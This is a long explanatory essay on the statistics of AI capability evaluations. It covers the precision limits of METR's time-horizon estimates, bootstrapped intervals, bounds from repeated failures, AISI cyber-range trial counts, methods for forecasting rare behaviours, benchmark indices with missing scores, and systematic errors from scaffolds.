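Suppose Opus 4.5 solves a task that takes a person 45 seconds. On the curve above, it should solve such tasks about 97% of the time. With the same slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would solve them 95% of the time and one with a 20-hour horizon 99% of the time, so one success barely helps distinguish them. A success on a 16-hour task would be more useful, because the two-hour model would solve it 23% of the time and the 20-hour model 53% of the time.

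The rule behind Ndzomga's filter, that a task's information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), puts a number on this. For METR's curve, one run of one task contributes β²*p*(1 − *p*) to the information about log₂ *h*. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and 0.029 for one that it solves 97% of the time, so the easier task contributes about a ninth as much. The 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less do even worse. For a model like Opus 4.5, all of them together are worth about six tasks at the horizon, at most. (A *failure* on a 45-second task would be quite informative, but the curve predicts only three in a hundred.)

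If the slope were known and the tasks independent, the standard error of the horizon, in doublings, would be

SE = 1/(β√(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)))

with the sum taken over the tasks. Thirty tasks right at the horizon, with a slope of 0.41, give a standard error of 0.9 doublings. A 95% interval from those tasks alone would run from the estimate divided by 3.4 to the estimate multiplied by 3.4. To bring that factor down to 1.8 would take 120 such tasks.

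In practice, the slope has to be estimated from the same results, which causes most of the trouble once a model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks. The curve then crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, so the horizon is an extrapolation. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 65% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through these two points reaches 50% at about 43 hours. If the model had solved 60% of the eight-hour tasks, the curve would reach 50% at 19 hours, and if it had solved 70%, at 210 hours. With about 30 long tasks, a difference of five percentage points is one or two tasks.

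If a model solves every task, each increase in *h* makes the results more probable, so no finite horizon fits best. The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale when a model fails every task.

### The top of METR's suite

METR anticipated this and released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. This brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

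The extra tasks helped. The table gives METR's estimates of the 50% horizon in minutes, with the 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was more than eleven times the lower end in the old version and about four times in the new one. GPT-5's interval didn't narrow by this measure, perhaps because its estimate had moved up towards the part of the suite with fewer tasks.

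The new tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for recent models rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and that what it is estimating has changed slightly. Replacing some of the tasks can apparently change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

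The suite still had few long tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), three quarters of the 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured human times take less than 1.3 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five, one fewer than in the original suite, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Most shorter tasks have measured times, so task lengths are least certain in the range that frontier models have reached.

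The gain in precision was lost with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower end, so the measurement was as imprecise as Opus 4.5's had been on the old suite. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be over 15 and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes everything from 15 to 40 hours, so we can't tell from the measurement whether the model had already reached her forecast for December.

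The lower bound is much more certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so it could almost certainly do some jobs that would take an engineer more than a day. But the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

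METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR has to build much longer ones. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. By September it was also relying on other tests. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

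### Where the intervals come from

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which treats the results as a stand-in for the larger pool of tasks that METR might have written. The suite's 228 tasks form 79 families of closely related tasks. A program draws 79 families at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, fits the curve to the resampled data and calculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

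The procedure explains why the intervals are so lopsided. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Suppose all the failures that limit a model's horizon are in three of the 79 families. The chance that a draw contains none of the three is (76/79)⁷⁹, or 4.7%. The interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of the horizons, so its upper end would come from a draw in which hardly anything limits the model. If the failures were spread over five families, the chance of missing them all would drop to 0.6%, and the upper end would come from a draw that still contained at least one of those families.

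A very high upper limit therefore mostly reflects how few task families constrain the estimate, and isn't evidence that the model might manage such long tasks. According to The Decoder, METR thought that Opus 4.5's upper limit of more than 20 hours on the original suite was probably noise from limited data.

The program draws whole families because an AI tends to succeed or fail at all the tasks in a family together, as with questions about the same passage in the reading test DROP. If all the families were the same size and the tasks within each family always had the same outcome, the 228 tasks would provide only as much information as 79 independent tasks, and the correct intervals would be 1.7 times as wide as those calculated without accounting for families. The actual number is somewhere between 79 and 228. As a compromise, METR fits the curve with each task's weight divided by the square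 root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as three tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, uses the same weights and bases its intervals on 1,000 draws of whole families.

Repeated runs can add even less than in Miller's example, as METR's results for GPT-5 show. On the original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Among the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only 3% of them.

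If runs of the mixed third of tasks are true coin flips, the correlation between two runs of the same task is two thirds. With a correlation of ρ, *n* runs of a task are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. That comes to 1.4 for six runs and would only reach 1.5 with unlimited runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds the same pattern across the whole data set. If runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, all the runs should have had the same outcome for about 60% of pairs of system and task, but they did for 83%. So METR can't make up for missing long tasks by running the existing ones more often.

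METR describes its intervals as the range to expect with a new set of tasks. Comparing models task by task on the same set, as Miller recommends, is more precise. When METR switched from its own software to a system developed by AISI, it tested five models on the original tasks with both. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, while the intervals for both models reached several hours. These differences reflect both chance variation between runs and the effect of the new set-up. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, which METR attributes to its scaffold.

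### When the curve has the wrong shape

More tasks of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct a mistake in the fitting or a curve that doesn't match how difficulty grows with length. The bootstrap misses such errors because it fits the same kind of curve every time. It also treats the human times as correct, so the confidence interval doesn't reflect the chance that a task listed at 16 hours takes people eight hours or thirty.

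METR found one such mistake itself and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The error was in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The penalty affects the curve most where there is little data. If it makes the curve too flat for a model that succeeds on most tasks, the curve crosses 50% at too long a task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is small compared with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but it is about a third of a doubling, or a month or so of progress at recent rates.

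Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined a more basic assumption. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same step in difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight. They replaced log₂ *t* with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data do:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*)

In this formula, α is the ability of an AI system and *f* converts human time into difficulty. As human time increases, difficulty may rise steeply or stay flat, but it can't fall. The conversion is the same for all 26 systems in the data. A second version also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, gives tasks in the same family a shared component, and accounts for the correlation between repeated runs.

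The fitted conversion is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems, although some take people fifteen times as long as others. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

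To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth. Both of their versions beat a straight-line model on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The straight-line model was a stronger baseline than METR's original method because it used one slope for all systems, which METR had found to predict better. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals, which shows that the choice of curve can matter more than sampling error.

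The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the horizons of frontier models or to doubt the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. But when they rescaled the ability α to fit METR's chart, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own horizons did. METR's series may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, but a less literal one of how long a task a system can do.

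The approach also depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, which is generally true of METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them in video understanding, and that another group found a weak relation in a broad set of economically relevant tasks. In those areas, adding long tasks would do little to locate a model's limit.

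### The 50% bar and the human times

One response to the shortage of hard tasks is to require more reliable success on the existing ones. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes this argument against the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. A model that succeeds half the time on nearly all of METR's tasks has exhausted the suite only at a 50% threshold. An 80% threshold leaves plenty of room for improvement, and a 95% threshold leaves even more. Marcus adds that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI, and that a 50% threshold doesn't address it.

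METR also publishes 80% horizons, and Naam puts Mythos Preview's at about four hours, which the suite can still measure. The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for anyone who wants to leave an agent to work unsupervised. But the 50% horizon is still useful, because someone who can try ten times and keep the best result has good reason to care about tasks the model completes half the time, or even a tenth of the time.

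METR has considered reporting a 99% horizon. It says this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design well and to time reliably with people. If Opus 4.5's curve holds at such short lengths, the model reaches 99% on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. To measure a 99% success rate to within one percentage point, an evaluator needs about 380 independent tasks of roughly that length, more than METR's whole suite contains. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring function, even a perfect model cannot score above 99%. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar, but it has not measured this.

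The other common objection is to the people whose times define the scale, whom Witkin calls an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is certainly small for any one task, typically about four attempts according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR averages only the successful attempts and uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it did for 29% of the tasks.

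METR replies that most of its baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It concedes that they probably take longer than an expert would in their own job, because they start each task unfamiliar with the project. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

This error distorts the trend only if its relative size changes with task length. If METR's people take three times as long as experts on every task, every horizon is three times too long in expert hours, but the slope of the curve and the doubling time don't change. It is quite possible that the factor grows with task length, since knowledge of a project probably saves more time on a two-day job than on a ten-minute one. This is hard to check because few of the longest tasks have measured times.

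Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may be as much as ten times faster than METR's baseliners. But at 80% success, the gap he finds between benchmark-based horizons and AI performance on real work is 33-fold inside OpenAI and 41-fold inside Google. Expert speed would therefore explain only part of the gap, and the rest must come from something else, such as how messy real tasks are.

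### Making longer tasks

METR can't create long tasks for its suite by stringing short ones together. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. To METR, a long task is a coherent piece of work that doesn't split into independent parts. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

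METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, tries to measure higher levels of capability with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

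Before the new tasks arrived, forecasters had begun to estimate long horizons indirectly. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five points on the index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These methods avoid the need for more hard tasks, but they assume that the relation between index and horizon holds beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

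Longer tasks would make it possible to test that assumption, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight line between human time and difficulty to continue beyond about 30 hours, the current maximum. There could be another flat stretch, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, and a check based on a straight-line model would not detect it. They recommend that any longer suite include a plot of difficulty against human time, so that readers can see where the line bends. If the line flattens beyond a week, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from one week to ten weeks, whereas if it gets steeper, even a large gain might barely change the horizon.

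## Rare successes and missing results

Even a test suite with plenty of long tasks can miss an ability that an agent shows only once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who gives the agent six attempts will almost certainly record a zero, the same score an agent without the ability would get. Other results are missing because nobody has run the test.

### What a row of failures rules out

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of solving a task on every run, and the runs are independent. It then fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising such a row of failures would be, so the evaluator can rule out every *p* at which it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

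*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate still possible | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

METR makes six runs per task. If all six fail, the agent's true success rate on that task could still be as high as 39%. At that rate, someone who ran the agent ten times would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

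Repeated failures on the same task can be weaker evidence of an agent's overall success rate than failures on different tasks. Suppose an agent fails six times on each of ten tasks. If the 60 failures were independent, they would limit its average success rate on similar tasks to about 5%. But if the agent either always or never solves a given task, the limit is 26%, the same as if it had tried each task once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the choice of tasks and the repeated attempts at each task as separate sources of variation.

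Rare behaviour matters more once a model has many users. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 test runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a million uses will produce about 100 cases. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, that would cost about $55,000.

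### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Small numbers of attempts also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It was the first model to complete the whole exercise, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. In May 2026, about a month after the model's launch, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

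Two checkpoints may have the same true success rate even if one succeeds in three of ten attempts and the other in six of ten. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% for the first and from 31% to 83% for the second, so a true rate of 45% for both would fit the results quite well.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so comparing the results directly is better. If the checkpoints were equally good and 20 attempts produced nine successes in total, chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

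The newer checkpoint succeeded on Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely but isn't decisive either. Even if the first checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which covers AISI's later report, gives three of ten. The one extra completion raises the measured rate by half, but it is very weak evidence of any change.

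Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only success or failure. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, so it usually got well into the exercise even when it failed. But ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent observations, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

Larger benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with three models and two scaffolds. With one run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make the model always choose the most probable next token. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent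 of their tokens, and these small differences led to different solution strategies. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise.

The gap between the leading models in AISI's narrower cyber tests was about that size. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Even if all 95 were expert-level, each score would have a margin of error of about nine points. AISI had earlier reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5, although the two reports may not have used the same tasks.

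### Estimating success without seeing it

Counting rare successes takes many runs, so researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two indirect methods in 2024. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that the methods make estimates more stable but systematically too low.

The first method divides a task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone, as if it had already done the earlier work, and measures how often it reaches the next one. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task. If the agent completes each of five stages 40% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. An evaluator who made 100 full runs would see no successes 36% of the time, and the standard error would be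 about as large as the success rate. With 100 runs of each stage, the standard error would be about 27% of the success rate, for a similar amount of work if the stages are equally long.

The product leaves out successes that don't follow the prescribed route. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. They first counted a full run as successful only if the agent gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order, and the real success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When they counted every run with the right final answer, as most evaluators would, it fell outside for seven, and the estimates were consistently too low. They deliberately chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the method. The bias would probably be worse for work such as debugging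 a large program, where an agent can often fix the problems in several orders.

The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that the agent can't complete even in stages. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, and a human expert reviews them from most to least probable and picks the first that looks like progress. To correct for this help, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) whenever the expert picks proposal number *i*. The factor is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

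This correction lowers the estimate far too much. If nearly every proposal at some step would work, the factor should be close to 1, but it can never be higher than 1/2. An agent that needs no help because its first proposal is right ten times in a row would still have an estimated chance of success of 1 in 1,024. In the experiments, the estimates had little relation to the real success rates and were always too low. Expert guidance can still show that a model is capable of a rare success, but someone has to read several proposals at every step, and the resulting probability isn't very useful.

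Milestone estimates tend to be too low, which is a problem for safety decisions. An estimate can serve as a rough lower bound because it covers only one way of doing the task, but using it as an upper bound is worse than having no estimate.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how often a model will show an unwanted behaviour across far more queries than an evaluator can test. Evaluation sets usually have hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. For each test query, the method measures an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can have a very small probability above zero. Elicitation probabilities therefore show how likely each refused query was to produce the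 behaviour, whereas a count of successes and failures would treat all the refused queries alike.

The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Following extreme value theory, the method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. Two more tenfold steps would halve it to 2 and then to 1, so among 100,000 queries the evaluator should expect one that produces the behaviour about 10% of the time. The behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each.

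Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low can give evaluators false reassurance. This method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

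A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that at least one does is 86%. The method can forecast this combined risk by drawing from both the measured and the extrapolated probabilities.

The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive later. That may be reasonable for ordinary users if the developer takes the queries from past usage, but attackers change their approach when it fails. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, a factor of a million, would go far beyond what they tested.

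It is also unclear how well the method would work for long agent tasks. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the model. An evaluator would have to estimate an agent's chance of completing a long task from repeated runs, and 100 runs of each of 1,000 tasks would cost $184,000 even at $1.84 per run. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling of ordinary text answers, the method's predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct three quarters of the time.

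### Joining incomplete score tables

Evaluators have never run most models on most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gathered results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, but they had only 1,324, less than a fifth. An average over whatever scores exist would be misleading, because a model that had only taken hard tests would look weak. Their method, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models at the same time:

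score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, but its measure of task difficulty is how long people take to complete the tasks, while difficulty in the index is calculated from the scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first and model B scores 27%, so A's ability is ten points above that benchmark's difficulty and B's is ten points below. Only A has a score on the second benchmark, and it is 50%, so that benchmark's difficulty equals A's ability. B is 20 points weaker than A, so it should score about 12% on the second benchmark. In practice, a computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores come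 as close as possible to the real ones.

A benchmark's slope determines the range of ability over which it is useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability, but worse at comparing a weak model with a strong one.

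Comparing models this way requires overlap in the benchmarks they have taken. If two groups of models had taken entirely separate sets of benchmarks, adding 50 points to the abilities of one group and the difficulties of its benchmarks would not change any predicted score, so the data would give no basis for comparing the groups. The original study left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of ability. On ARC-AGI, the step from 98% to 99% represents about 18 times as much ability as the step from 50% to 51%, so a few faulty questions could greatly change a model's estimated ability. For a similar reason, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model had done well.

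The scores are also not missing at random. Developers may publish only the results that make a model look good and leave out the weaker ones. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report weak results as well as strong ones.

### What a point on the index means

The scale's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The original study set the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande to zero, and on that scale GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Neither score has a margin of error on the index, because Epoch uses these two models to define the scale.

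Comparing the sizes of gaps is more reasonable, but that depends on the shape of the curve. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Using a logistic curve means assuming, without having measured it, that a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

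*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter, using six models' scores on the MMLU exam questions and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Each unit of improvement on MMLU was associated with 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro on a logistic scale, but 1.98 units on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are rough because they are based on only six models.

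Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, doubts that combining many benchmarks produces a real unit of progress. Because people tend to build tests that distinguish between the models available at the time, many benchmarks may share the same distortions. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend could provide only about as much evidence as three independent observations. This is a good reason to trust the order of the models more than the distances between them.

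Claims about the speed of progress depend on how far apart models are in capability. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier had been 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before, just short of the doubling they were looking for. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced false positives in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study.

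A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the fitted curves predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests how well models interpret images. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low index value and still be very capable in its own field. Someone looking for one dangerous ability should therefore not rely on the general index. Epoch's separate cybersecurity index includes benchmarks that the general one leaves out.

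### Models without results

In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon. METR has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A flat stretch at the end of its chart could therefore just mean that METR hasn't tested the strongest new models.

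Forecasters already use the capabilities index as a rough substitute for time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on the index correlates closely with the logarithm of its time horizon (R² = 0.85). Their formula puts GPT-5's horizon at about 180 minutes, above METR's original estimate of 138 minutes but well within that estimate's confidence interval.

The gaps make it hard to study what drives progress. Costa examined the public record for 62 models up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had estimates of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), but only eight of the 27 closed models did. The horizons were all for closed models. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a horizon, too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods. Costa chose the models for this purpose,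 so the proportions don't describe the whole field. The sample also seems to exclude older measurements, because METR's log lists results added in 2025 for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.

The lack of results for unreleased models is a bigger gap. METR sometimes tests a model before its release, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5, but publishes time horizons only for models that are already public. A company may therefore use a new model internally for months before outsiders see any measurement of it. Until then, the latest public measurements are of the company's previous model, and outsiders cannot tell how much the two models differ.

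Published results also go out of date. If the best horizon doubles every *T* months, a measurement that described the frontier *d* months ago is now too low by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is a little over four months. If the doubling time is four months, a two-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.4, so a measured horizon of 30 hours would correspond to about 42 hours today. Such a delay is realistic, since METR added GPT-5.2 to its page in February 2026, about two months after the model came out.

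The doubling time is uncertain too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Over two months, the correction would be a factor of 1.2 with the first estimate and 1.3 with the second.

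All these factors are small compared with the interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But as long as AI keeps improving, an old measurement always underestimates current capabilities, and running the old model more times doesn't correct this. The delays also add up. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and the public measurement is two months old, the figure is too low by a factor of 2.8.

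## Errors that more test runs do not remove

Averaging over more runs and tasks reduces chance errors, which tend to cancel out, but not systematic errors, which push results in the same direction every time. If a badly chosen time limit cuts an agent off on one task in ten, it will do so in every run, and more runs will only narrow the margin of error around a score that is too low.

Suppose an agent could solve 60% of a large pool of tasks under favourable conditions, but a poor set-up lowers its success rate to 50%. With 50 tasks, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 64%, which still includes the agent's real capability. With 5,000 tasks, it would run from 48.6% to 51.4%. The bigger test is more precise and also more misleading, because anyone who trusts the interval will now rule out the correct figure. If *b* is the systematic error, *p* the success rate in the set-up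 and *n* the number of independent tasks, the typical distance between the result and the true capability is

√(*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here that is about 12 percentage points with 50 tasks and 10 points with 5,000. No number of tasks would bring it below 10.

In his audit of the evidence for AI progress, Costa writes that a benchmark result depends on the benchmark version, the prompts and scaffold, the budget, the grader and the date, as well as the model. A mistake in any of these can raise or lower the score, depending on the mistake.

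### Scaffolds that hold a model back

Weak elicitation lowers scores, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

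The lower score, 62.7%, comes from the Foundation's Standard scaffold. This scaffold is the same for every company's models, so the Foundation treats its score as the one to use when comparing Astra with competitors. The higher score, 99.9%, comes from a scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text available to a model as it works. It measures what Astra can do with its own developer's tools. Repeating the first test a hundred times would have produced a very good estimate of the lower score without showing that Astra could reach the higher one.

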